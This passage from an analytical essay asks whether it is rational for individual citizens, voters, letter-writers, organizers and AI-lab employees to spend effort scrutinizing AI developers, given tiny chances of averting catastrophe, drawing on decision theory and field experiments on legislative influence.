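Kosonen proposes that people who discount small probabilities should ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference. She considers several justifications, including rules that everyone should follow and the evidence that one person's choice gives about other people's choices. Another is the philosopher Julia Nefsky's view that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result doesn't depend on it. A vote contributes to a candidate's victory if the result is still open and the candidate still needs votes when it is cast, even if the final margin is thousands.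 Nefsky's view explains why people who voted for the winner feel that they helped. But the citizen can't use it to work out how much her contribution is worth, so she can't compare that value with 300 dollars.

A reader who commented on *Summary* asks why the group's probability should matter to a person who controls only her own act, since the combined chance doesn't describe any of her options. Kosonen argues that discounting fails either way. If people should consider the group's chance, it is too large to ignore. If they shouldn't, they will sometimes bring about disasters that they could easily have prevented, which makes discounting implausible. The second part is less conclusive, since a discounter can say that a rule for individuals needn't produce good results for groups. But she would have to accept that following the rule could let the asteroid hit, and an altruist who adopted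 the rule in order to act sensibly would then have little reason to keep it.

None of this gives the citizen a new reason to act. Once she stops discounting, she is back to expected value.

### The cost of refusing long shots

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory about uncertain choices has an unattractive consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 percent. She accepts, and he keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 exchanges her ticket for an unimaginably long life has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and she dies that night.

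If a person should accept every exchange, she should give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and Wilkinson calls it fanaticism. If she should refuse one of the exchanges, then at that point even an enormous increase in the prize can't make up for a tiny drop in its probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. She could avoid both conclusions by denying that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first, but few people want to deny that.

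Wilkinson finds fanaticism counterintuitive but accepts it because he thinks the alternatives are worse, partly because anyone who rejects it must let their ranking of options depend on events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that nobody can consistently satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in their full generality. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness has serious problems of its own, especially when infinite payoffs are possible.

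The citizen doesn't have to settle this dispute, which concerns arbitrarily small probabilities and arbitrarily large prizes. Her chance is one in 10 billion, and 340 million lives are at stake. Someone can consistently refuse the devil's last ticket and still count a chance like hers. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, makes a related point about projects meant to protect the long-term future. He finds it hard to identify a view that dismisses them without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors, though he thinks it would be naive to put such projects above everything else at odds of one in a quadrillion.

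A seat belt has perhaps one chance in 20 million of saving the driver's life on a short trip. At 10 million dollars a life, that chance is worth 50 cents, while the three seconds it takes to fasten the belt are worth less than 3 cents. Drivers who applied Buffon's threshold to each trip would never wear one. The citizen's chance is 500 times smaller than the driver's, and her ten hours are worth more than 10,000 times as much as the driver's three seconds. A selfish person can therefore wear a seat belt and ignore AI developers without being inconsistent.

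### Unlimited losses

The calculations so far have used a finite loss. In 2009, the climate economist Martin Weitzman showed how an ordinary economic model can produce an infinite one, a result he called the dismal theorem. The theorem uses the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In one standard version, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable to someone who loses 90 percent of her income, and 10,000 times as valuable to someone who loses 99 percent. The theorem also assumes a "fat tail", which means that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its severity increases.

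| Share of income lost | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 99.9 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

In this illustration, each row is ten times less likely than the one above it but contributes ten times as much to the total. If the rows continue forever, the total grows without limit, and society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst cases. If each row were instead 1,000 times less likely than the one above it, the total would stay close to 1. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural for unprecedented dangers, because people have too little experience to rule out extreme outcomes.

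William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm of losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. The second condition doesn't fit how people behave. Someone who valued survival this way would pay nearly all she had to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin, yet people accept larger risks whenever they drive to a shop. Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending. He thought the model needed a finite limit on the loss, and he stressed that the spending it justifies then depends heavily on where that limit is set.

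If the loss L were infinite, apathy would never be rational, because e × p × L would be greater than any cost as long as e was above zero. Even a selfish citizen with one chance in a trillion trillion of making a difference should then spend the ten hours. But she should also do anything else that might reduce the risk, however slightly, and she couldn't choose among those acts by comparing their value, since each would be infinitely valuable. If she thought a letter in favour of strict rules had some chance of helping and some chance of doing harm, she would have an infinite reason to send it and an infinite reason not to. The value of a statistical life avoids this problem because it is finite.

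### Rules other than expected value

Most economists and philosophers treat maximizing expected utility as the standard of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: unbounded value, aversion to risk, goods that people can't compare, and probabilities that nobody can state precisely.

In 1974, the political scientists John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina offered voters a rule that doesn't require probabilities. Regret here is the difference between what a person gets and the best she could have got, given what actually happened. Their rule, minimax regret, is to choose the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. A voter who goes to the polls will at worst regret a wasted trip. If she stays at home and her candidate loses by a single vote, or by a coin toss after a tie, she will regret it a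 great deal. On their assumptions, she should vote if she values the better result more than four times as much as the time and effort of voting, no matter how unlikely a tie is.

If the citizen scrutinizes developers, the most she can regret is wasting 300 dollars. If she does nothing and her ten hours would have prevented the catastrophe, her regret is 10 million dollars minus the 300 she saved. Under the minimax regret rule, she should therefore act even if she is selfish. The rule would also explain why the closeness of the election had so little effect on turnout in Sanders's survey, though duty explains it equally well.

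Critics replied in 1975 that anyone who followed this rule would never cross the street to vote, because a car might kill her on the way and she would regret that more than losing an election. The rule gives every possible outcome equal importance, however unlikely. The same problem arises when the citizen decides whether to write a letter. If her letter might instead tip policy the wrong way and cause the catastrophe, her largest regret is 10,000,300 dollars from writing and 9,999,700 dollars from not writing, so under the rule she should stay silent. The rule is a poor guide to whether scrutiny is worthwhile, because a possibility nobody takes seriously can reverse its result.

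The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory keeps probabilities but lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the formula for the simplest case. A prize y that a person wins with probability q, with nothing otherwise, is worth

**r(q) × u(y)**

Here u measures how good the prize is, and the function r reflects her attitude to risk. It rises from 0 when the prize is impossible to 1 when it is certain. For someone averse to risk, r(q) might be q squared, so a 50 percent chance of the prize would count as 25 percent.

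On Buchak's theory, caution nearly doubles the value of scrutiny, to about 6,700 dollars for the altruist, because extinction is the outcome a cautious person most wants to avoid. The theory applies to everything that might happen, so the figure to square is the citizen's overall chance of survival. That chance is 99 percent, and her ten hours raise it by one in 10 billion. Squaring her chance of survival with and without those hours nearly doubles the difference between them. If she squared only the one chance in 10 billion, as though her influence were a lottery ticket, it would shrink to almost nothing. Caution would lower the value of scrutiny if extinction were likely. At a 99 percent risk, the same increase in the chance of survival would count for a fiftieth of its expected value.

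Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that adjustments for risk should matter little in moral decisions. He claims that when people consider each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

The table applies the rules to the ten-hour decision, using Buffon's threshold for ignoring small probabilities. The altruist gives each of 340 million Americans a hundredth of the weight she gives herself.

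| Rule | Selfish citizen | Altruistic citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No (0.1 cents) | Yes (3,400 dollars) |
| Ignore unlikely extreme outcomes | No (0.1 cents) | Yes (3,400 dollars) |
| Ignore unlikely situations | No | No |
| Ignore them only if the group's chance is also tiny | No (0.1 cents) | Yes (3,400 dollars) |
| Limited concern | No (0.1 cents) | Only if the limit is above 300,000 times her own death |
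| Risk-weighted choice | No (0.2 cents) | Yes (6,700 dollars) |
| Minimax regret | Yes, unless acting could backfire | Yes, unless acting could backfire |
| Expected value with an unlimited loss | Yes | Yes |

The selfish citizen should scrutinize AI developers only if she follows minimax regret or treats her possible loss as unlimited, and either approach would also justify absurd precautions. More rules support scrutiny for the altruist. She can reject it only by ignoring her chance of making a difference because it is so small, or by giving relatively little weight to very large numbers of people. But if that chance is much smaller than one in 100 million, most of the other rules will also favor doing something else.

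She may not know which rule is correct. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she calculates an expected utility across the rules and gives any credence to a reckless one, she has to be reckless herself. A 1 percent credence in the unlimited loss, for example, would outweigh a 99 percent credence in all the other rules together. She can avoid this by acting only on the rule she finds most credible, but then a slight change of mind about decision theory could reverse her decision about the letter.

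## How much one citizen can change

Whether the altruistic citizen should spend the ten hours depends heavily on her influence. The figure of 1 in 100 million used so far is only an illustration. Political scientists have estimated some of the inputs to the true figure, including the chance that one vote decides an election and the effect of a few letters on a legislator.

### One vote

A single vote can decide a presidential election only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state's electors. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election to estimate the chance that each state's electors would be needed. They multiplied this by the chance that the state would be tied if its electors were needed, because a state that usually votes one way is more likely to be close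 when the whole country has shifted. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The average for American voters was one in 60 million.

That average is well below the estimate from Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan's simple model, which divides 17 by the number of votes and gives about one in 8 million for an electorate the size of 2008's. The model assumes a close race decided by a single national count, but in 2008 most Americans lived in states that were unlikely to decide the election.

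Models that treat each vote as the toss of a slightly biased coin put the chance of a tie far lower still, at practically zero in a large electorate. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance can't be much below 1/n, where n is the number of voters, unless one side is almost certain to win. He assumes only that the probability of each vote share rises to a single peak and then falls. The underdog wins in about n/2 of the possible counts. All of them lie further from the peak than a tie does, so none is more likely than a tie. If the underdog's chance of winning is u, the probability of a tie is therefore at least about 2u/n. In a Senate race with 4 million voters and an underdog who has a 20 percent chance, that minimum is about one in 10 million. The proof covers elections with one count,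 so it doesn't apply directly to the electoral college.

The outcome of the election would only partly determine what happens with AI. Suppose one candidate is 25 percentage points more likely than the other to bring in rules that would remove a fifth of the risk. Electing that candidate would then reduce the risk by 5 percent on average, and the average voter's influence, e, would be about 8 in 10 billion. In the closest states it would be 50 in 10 billion.

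For a selfish citizen with 100,000 dollars at stake, the average vote is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. It is worth about 28,000 dollars to all Americans combined, so an altruist can justify 300 dollars' worth of effort if she gives each stranger about 1/94 of the weight she gives herself. In the closest states, a vote is worth 170,000 dollars to Americans, and a weight of 1/570 is enough. If she counts the whole world, the required weight falls to about 1/2,200 for the average vote and 1/13,000 for a vote in the closest states.

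These figures assume that the ten hours produce a vote she would not otherwise have cast. If she always votes, her reading matters only if it changes her choice. A switch counts double, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. If she has a one in ten chance of switching to the safer candidate, her influence is a fifth of the figures above, and the weights she needs rise to 1 in 19 and 1 in 113. A loyal party voter is much less likely than that to switch.

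The 5 percent is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody has measured how much of the risk a president controls. If both candidates would handle AI the same way, a vote does not change the risk, however close the election is.

### Letters and calls to state legislators

Between elections, a citizen can write to her representatives, and researchers have tested the effect of this in randomized experiments. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes the first, which Daniel Bergan ran with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one group. The emails had a significant effect on two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of the evidence, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of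 three emails per legislator.

A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails amount to about one for every thousand constituents. If legislators respond to the share of their constituents who write, about 760 people would have to write to a member of the United States House to have the same effect.

Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, repeated the test by telephone in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned 148 legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to help to their legislator's office. Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

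More calls did not produce more support. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls are enough. The issue in the study, bullying, had received little coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it, so he expects smaller effects on well-publicized and polarizing issues.

The Michigan effect averages about half a percentage point per call. If one legislator's vote decides a bill one time in 100, a call has roughly one chance in 18,000 of changing the outcome. Both experiments are imprecise because they included so few legislators. The true effects could easily be half as large, and each study followed only one issue.

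Contact might work because many legislators would follow local opinion if they knew what it was. A third experiment fits this explanation. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data and found that legislators seem to have passed the results on to colleagues, which would make the total effect about twice as large as first reported. But a letter may not have the same effect, because a survey of people chosen by researchers is better evidence of local opinion than letters from whoever felt like writing.

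Legislators don't always want the information. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' views on a website. Only 11 percent did so in one study and 2.3 percent in the other. Those who looked were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. The New Mexico legislators received figures on proposals they were about to vote on, which may explain much of the difference.

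New Hampshire now lets people register an opinion on a bill online, and the results are much less encouraging than Bergan's. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compared more than 170,000 sign-ins from 2025 with the committee votes that followed. Committees agreed with the majority of sign-ins after 49 percent of hearings. They agreed 64 percent of the time when fewer than ten people had signed in, but only about a third of the time when 100 or more had. This suggests that signing in on a divisive bill achieves very little. It doesn't prove that extra sign-ins do harm, because the bills that drew the most concerned subjects like abortion and vaccines, on which legislators had probably already made up their minds.

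### Getting through to Congress

Congress receives more than 81 million communications a year, according to Noveck in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. *Writing Your Representatives* found the same number in a 2023 article that gives no source. That is about 2,900 a week for each of the 535 members, so twenty-two calls in a fortnight would be less than half a percent of a member's incoming messages.

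Most citizens don't contact their member of Congress in a given year. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told Congress that 22 percent of 1,001 adults surveyed said they had contacted their member in the past year. Neblo thinks the true figure is about one in seven, because politically active people are more likely to answer surveys and people exaggerate their activity. Among those who had not made contact, more than 40 percent believed that members don't care about their concerns, about 35 percent thought members wouldn't change their minds, and more than 47 percent found it too difficult or time-consuming.

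Neblo calls this frustration rather than apathy, since over 70 percent of respondents were willing to engage with their members. It is also apathy as the term is used here, because many of them stay silent thinking writing is a lot of trouble and won't change anything. The experiments suggest that some of these people underestimate their influence, at least over state legislators on obscure bills.

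No comparable experiment has measured how letters affect votes in Congress, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from the states. *Writing Your Representatives* cautiously assumes smaller effects than the two experiments found, and uses voting records to estimate how often a small shift in votes would reverse a result. It estimates that changing one outcome in Michigan takes about 17,000 messages. To get a figure for Congress, it scales this number up by population, then doubles it because Congress gets more attention from everyone else. The median estimate for changing one outcome in Congress is 2.2 million messages, with a 90 percent range from 810,000 to 17 million.

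Suppose changing one vote in Congress leads, in one case in five, to a law that survives the other chamber, the president and the courts, and that this law would remove 5 percent of the risk. One letter then has an influence of 1 in 220 million, about the same as a vote in one of the closest states. The range is 1 in 81 million to 1 in 1.7 billion. At 1 in 220 million, the letter is worth a twentieth of a cent to the citizen and $155,000 to Americans as a group.

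A letter has two advantages over a vote. It works just as well from a state that always votes the same way, where a presidential vote has almost no chance of mattering. It also takes less time to repeat, because she spends most of the ten hours learning and might need only half an hour for a second letter. That half hour would cost her 15 dollars, so a weight of about 1 in 10,000 on each stranger would justify it.

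The kind of letter a citizen sends may matter a good deal. In a survey of senior congressional staff cited by *Writing Your Representatives*, respondents said they gave the most weight to in-person visits, then to individual messages, then to lobbyists, and the least to form letters. Staff have a reason to say they listen to constituents, so their ranking is more informative than the amount of weight they claim to give each. Form letters may soon count for even less, because the AI tools that Noveck recommends to Congress can automatically remove identical submissions.

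ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, reports that it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials and, since mid-2025, has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. On the model above, 195,000 messages would have about a 10 percent chance of changing one vote in Congress. But the model applies to campaigns about a bill that is coming to a vote, and *Writing Your Representatives* describes ControlAI's form letter as a general warning about extinction that names no bill. The count also doesn't show how many different people wrote, and nobody has compared the officials who received messages with similar officials who didn't. The count is good evidence that many people will write about AI when someone makes it easy. It is unknown whether the messages helped to secure the briefings, or whether either has changed a vote.

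### When most letters change nothing

Most of the 22 calls probably did nothing, and one or two tipped the legislator's decision, although dividing 12 percentage points among them makes it look as if each had a small effect. If so, a citizen might reason that her own letter will almost certainly do nothing.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that people shouldn't be deterred from acting just because one person's action will probably make no difference. Suppose that every thousandth letter about a bill wins it one more supporter in Congress, and the letters in between have no effect. A citizen who has no idea how many letters have already arrived has one chance in 1,000 of sending the letter that wins a supporter. Her expected effect is therefore a thousandth of a supporter, the same as the average effect per letter. Kagan's own example was a butcher who orders chickens in batches,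 so one customer's purchase usually makes no difference but occasionally triggers an order for a whole batch.

Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, replied that real supply chains contain buffers. Shops expect to throw some food away, and producers don't respond to tiny changes in orders. A customer may therefore have good reason to think her purchase is far from any threshold, and its expected effect can be far below the average effect of a purchase.

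An example with a single threshold shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a committee will take up an AI bill if at least 10,000 people write, and the citizen expects about 12,000 letters from other people. If the committee acts, the average letter accounts for one 12,000th of the result. Her letter changes the outcome only if exactly 9,999 other people write. The chance of this depends on how far the actual number might be from 12,000. The table gives this uncertainty as the standard deviation of a bell curve, so the actual number has about a two-thirds chance of falling within one standard deviation of 12,000.

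| Standard deviation | Chance that her letter decides | Compared with the average of 1 in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 letters | 1 in 3.8 million | About 300 times smaller |
| 1,000 letters | 1 in 19,000 | About a third smaller |
| 2,000 letters | 1 in 8,300 | Nearly half as large again |

Budolfson's objection is very strong in the first row, where the committee is almost certain to receive more letters than it needs, but has no force in the last. Similarly, Ord's proof about elections gives a useful lower limit only when the result is in real doubt. Uncertainty about the threshold has the same effect as uncertainty about the count. If the citizen knew that exactly 12,000 others would write, but thought the committee's threshold might be anywhere from 8,000 to 14,000, her letter would still have a reasonable chance of being decisive.

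For letters about AI, both numbers are usually very uncertain, which supports Kagan's view. The buffers are probably largest where a member of Congress holds a safe seat and the party has a settled position, because no plausible number of letters would change that member's vote. A buffer that reduced the citizen's influence by a factor of 300 would lower it from 1 in 220 million to 1 in 66 billion. She would then have to care about each American more than half as much as about herself to justify the ten hours.

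The estimates for voting don't depend on this dispute. Gelman and colleagues calculated the chance of a tie from forecasts instead of assuming that each voter has an average effect, so their estimates already account for a safe state's buffer by giving a tie there a low probability.

### Donors, organizers and insiders

Some people's requests get more attention than others'. Magee recounts that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Each office was randomly assigned an email that described the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman stress that these were ordinary donors whom the offices didn't already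 know, and they expect big donors to get access much more readily.

In earlier experiments, which had the opposite result, congressional staff drew up imaginary schedules and gave an advantage to constituents but not to people connected with a political action committee. Staff may well have behaved better in an exercise than they do at work, so the field experiment deserves more trust. But it measured access, and a meeting doesn't always change a vote.

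Influence also varies for reasons other than money or knowledge. In another experiment Magee describes, state legislators answered 60.5 percent of emails signed with a typically white name and 55.3 percent of identical emails signed with a typically Black name.

Organizers can achieve far more than donors because they get many other people to act. An organization working on health care reform sent its 3,750 members different versions of an email asking them to sign a pledge. Only 3.7 percent of members who got the standard version signed, compared with 11 percent of those whose email repeated their own words from an earlier survey, a difference of about 73 signatures per 1,000 people. In a trial across 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organizers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents to a campaign against selling alcohol to young people. The campaign changed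 how police, shops and event sponsors behaved.

Suppose an organizer spends 2,000 hours in a year and prompts 10,000 letters to Congress that nobody would otherwise have sent. If the letters' effects add up, her influence is about 1 in 22,000. She produces 50 letters for every ten hours she works, while a citizen who spends ten hours studying and writing produces one. An ordinary citizen can do a little of this by persuading friends to write. Early supporters may help even without persuading anyone directly, since an experiment with 400 online petitions found that people were somewhat more likely to sign those that already displayed more signatures.

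Experts can get lawmakers to listen when other people can't. Noveck reports that the Federation of American Scientists recruited more than 600 volunteer scientists, who supplied information and questions for over 40 congressional hearings. Showing that expertise changes decisions is harder. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect on legislators' positions. But the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, and much of a lobbyist's influence may come from relationships built over years.

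Nobody has measured the influence of AI developers' employees, but rough arithmetic suggests that it is large. If 10,000 employees together control half of the risk, their average influence is 1 in 20,000, about 10,000 times that of a voter in one of the closest states. The table compares this with the other estimates, using the same ten hours and 300 dollars for each and counting only Americans in the weights.

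| Person and act | Influence (e) | Worth to herself | Weight on each stranger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voter | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.008 cents | 1 in 94 |
| Voter in one of the closest states | 1 in 200 million | 0.05 cents | 1 in 570 |
| Citizen writing to Congress | 1 in 220 million | 0.05 cents | 1 in 515 |
| Average employee of an AI developer | 1 in 20,000 | 5 dollars | 1 in 5.8 million |
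| Executive or official who can remove 1 percent of the risk | 1 in 100 | 1,000 dollars | None |

The employee's figure assumes that she can use her influence in ten hours, for example by reading a safety report and raising a problem with the right person. A purely selfish employee would still stay apathetic, because 5 dollars is worth less to her than the ten hours. But the effort is worthwhile if she cares even slightly about strangers, so hardly anyone in her position could justify apathy by the time alone. If she might lose a job worth 300,000 dollars by speaking up, the weight she must give to strangers' interests rises to about 1 in 5,700, which is still less than a typical voter needs.

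The selfish test requires a person to remove 1/333 of the risk, so at most 333 people could pass it if their contributions added up. More could pass if several people can each veto the same release. Suppose five managers must all approve a system that carries a tenth of the total risk. Each manager could remove up to that much risk by refusing when the other four are ready to approve. For each of them, ten hours spent checking the system could be worth as much as 10,000 dollars in personal safety, if the check would reveal the danger and the company would respect the veto.

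## What scrutiny costs and whether it helps a citizen push in the right direction

The estimates of influence so far assume that people push policy in a direction that lowers risk. But a manager can also use influence to veto a safe system, and a citizen's letter can help pass a harmful law. People can vote without knowing much, but scrutiny consists largely of learning, which is useful only if it leads them to act differently and better.

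### What study is worth

Let r be the chance that the policy a citizen backs is the one that lowers the risk. Suppose that backing the wrong policy raises the risk by as much as backing the right one lowers it. Her average effect is then r × e − (1 − r) × e, and the altruist's test becomes

**(2r − 1) × e × p × L × (1 + aN) > c**

The factor 2r − 1 accounts for the chance that she is wrong. It is negative when r is below 0.5, so in that case she does harm on average.

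Suppose r is 0.55 before she studies, and nine and a half hours of reading would raise it to 0.65. The factor 2r − 1 would triple from 0.1 to 0.3, and so would the expected benefit of her letter. With an influence of 1 in 100 million, the expected benefit to Americans would grow from 34,000 to 102,000 dollars. The reading would therefore add 68,000 dollars and cost her 285, which is worthwhile if she values a stranger's benefit at least 1/240 as much as her own. A selfish citizen would gain little, since the improvement in her own safety is worth only a fiftieth of a cent because the value of study is still multiplied by e.

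Studying the issue can raise r only if it sometimes changes her mind. Suppose she is 55 percent confident that strict rules are better, and her reading has a 65 percent chance of pointing to the better policy, whichever that is. There is a 48.5 percent chance that it will point away from strict rules, in which case she should switch, because she will be about 60 percent confident in the alternative. If the reading had only a 54 percent chance of pointing to the better policy, she should keep her first opinion whatever she read, and the hours would be wasted. They would also be wasted if she were too loyal to a party or a cause to switch.

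Writing the letter takes half an hour, or 15 dollars, so even at r = 0.55 it is worth sending for anyone who gives strangers a weight above about 1 in 2,300. By this arithmetic, someone whose weight is 1 in 1,000 does better to write the letter without doing the reading. If she plans to write ten letters, however, the same reading adds 680,000 dollars, and a weight of 1 in 2,400 is enough to justify it. Reading looks most worthwhile for people with a lot of influence. A manager whose veto could remove a tenth of the risk would gain 2,000 dollars' worth of personal safety by raising r from 0.55 to 0.65.

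### Why it is hard to know which AI policy helps

For AI, r may be close to 0.5 even after a lot of reading. Experts give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and they disagree about whether particular rules would reduce it. A citizen who cares about more than extinction must also consider what a rule would delay, such as new medicines and higher incomes.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that a journal published the following year, examined this trade-off. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries some risk of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

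**yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth from AI**

Jones values a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, multiplying it by six gives 6 percent, which is below the 10 percent threshold, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the result is 12 percent and society should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk rates to illustrate the point. The right policy here depends on whether the risk is 1 or 2 percent, and nobody can currently measure it precisely enough to tell.

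If using AI carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, how long society should keep using it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If it loses value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction and a 57 percent rise in consumption.

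People with different incomes can also reach different answers from the same facts. Under the cautious assumption, someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times her own yearly consumption, so she would want AI development to stop even at a yearly risk of 1 percent. Someone who consumes half the average values it at only 2.5 times her own and would want development to continue even at 2 percent, so no single policy is right for both.

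In Jones's second model, the risk comes once, when society adopts the AI. Under the cautious assumption, the gamble is worthwhile if the risk is below 4.9 percent. If AI would also halve death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29 percent. The 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is just above the first limit and far below the second, so a citizen who accepted that estimate would still need a view on how much AI will reduce death rates to decide whether the gamble is worthwhile.

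These models compare using the AI with not using it, but most proposed rules are less drastic. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk. Even a careful analyst can easily go wrong in studying such delays. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a blog post, extends his model to temporary pauses. An August 2025 update reports a mistake in the code behind its table of the best pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some of the cases.

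A citizen can raise r by choosing a policy that is less likely to be a mistake. Requiring developers to publish their safety tests would delay fewer benefits than a ban, but it would probably also lower e, because it would remove less of the risk. She needs a higher r if backing the wrong policy does more harm than backing the right one does good. If it does twice as much harm, r must be above two-thirds before she acts, and the study that raised it to 0.65 would leave her with good reason to stay silent.

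### Whether poorly informed citizens should stay out

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that many citizens should not vote. In *Voting Ethics*, he argues that nobody has a duty to vote, but that anyone who does must have good evidence that their choice will serve the common good. Good intentions aren't enough, just as they wouldn't excuse an untrained person who performed surgery.

Brennan accepts that a single vote almost never matters. He relies instead on what he calls the Clean Hands Principle, which forbids taking part in a collectively harmful activity when refraining requires little sacrifice. In his example, 100 people are about to shoot an innocent child and invite someone else to fire a 101st shot. The child will die either way, but most people think joining in would be wrong.

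Unlike the firing squad, which is certain to do harm, poorly informed citizens may do none. If a million of them each have a 55 percent chance of backing the better policy, and their mistakes are independent, nearly all the pressure they create will cancel out and the remainder will almost certainly favor the better policy. Brennan's argument applies better when people's mistakes lean in one direction, as Caplan thinks they often do. If r is 0.45 for everyone, each letter does an expected 34,000 dollars of damage to Americans. A citizen who hasn't studied the subject can hardly tell whether her own r is 0.45 or 0.55.

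Arvan (2011), in *People Do Not Have a Duty to Avoid Voting Badly*, bases an objection to Brennan on this difficulty. To avoid voting badly, a person has to discover that her beliefs are mistaken, which may take years of education and may mean losing friends and peace of mind. Arvan considers a bad policy that costs the economy $33 billion. Shared among 300 million people, that is about $110 each (he puts it at $200), much less than it might cost one voter to understand the policy's flaws. So Brennan can't say that avoiding bad votes always requires little sacrifice.

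Arvan's objection applies well to people with lifelong political convictions, who have no reason to doubt their own judgment. It is weaker for AI policy, where many citizens know that they know very little. They can stay silent without first studying the subject. But if the people who do write are less careful than they are, their silence gives those writers more influence. Brennan's principle also gives well-informed citizens no reason to speak up.

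She may not need much education anyway. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians who had faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the industry supported voted much like well-informed voters. On one measure, the two groups' support differed by less than a percentage point, while voters with neither the knowledge nor this shortcut differed from the well-informed by 49 points. Lupia's scoring gave credit for some blank answers. Correcting this widens the first gap to about 3 points and narrows the second to 36, so the shortcut still helped a great deal.

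In the formula, if a citizen takes the shortcut of spending five minutes checking who supports a bill, and this raises r from 0.55 to 0.60, it adds 34,000 dollars to the expected benefit of a letter and costs 2.50 dollars. But the Californians had an unusually clear signal, because the insurers' interest in the price of insurance was obvious. An AI developer might support a safety rule because the rule works, or because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The citizen would do better to check whether groups that usually disagree support the same bill.

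### Ignoring dangers that one person could insure against

People also neglect unlikely disasters when the outcome doesn't depend on what anyone else does. A homeowner who buys flood insurance gets the whole benefit herself, so her e is effectively 1 for the financial loss. Yet most American homeowners don't buy flood or earthquake insurance unless someone requires it.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, explain this by the cost of finding out how likely the disaster is. Their 2001 draft, *Ignoring Disaster*, gives the homeowner three options: ignore insurance, investigate it, or buy a policy at once from the first insurer she contacts. Suppose a policy is worth 40 dollars more to her than its price, but investigating it would take two hours of her time, worth 60 dollars. She is then better off ignoring it, unless she trusts insurers enough to buy without investigating.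 If the disaster were twice as likely, the policy would be worth about 80 dollars more than its price, and investigating would be worthwhile. Because of the search cost, it can be rational to ignore dangers that seem less likely than some threshold.

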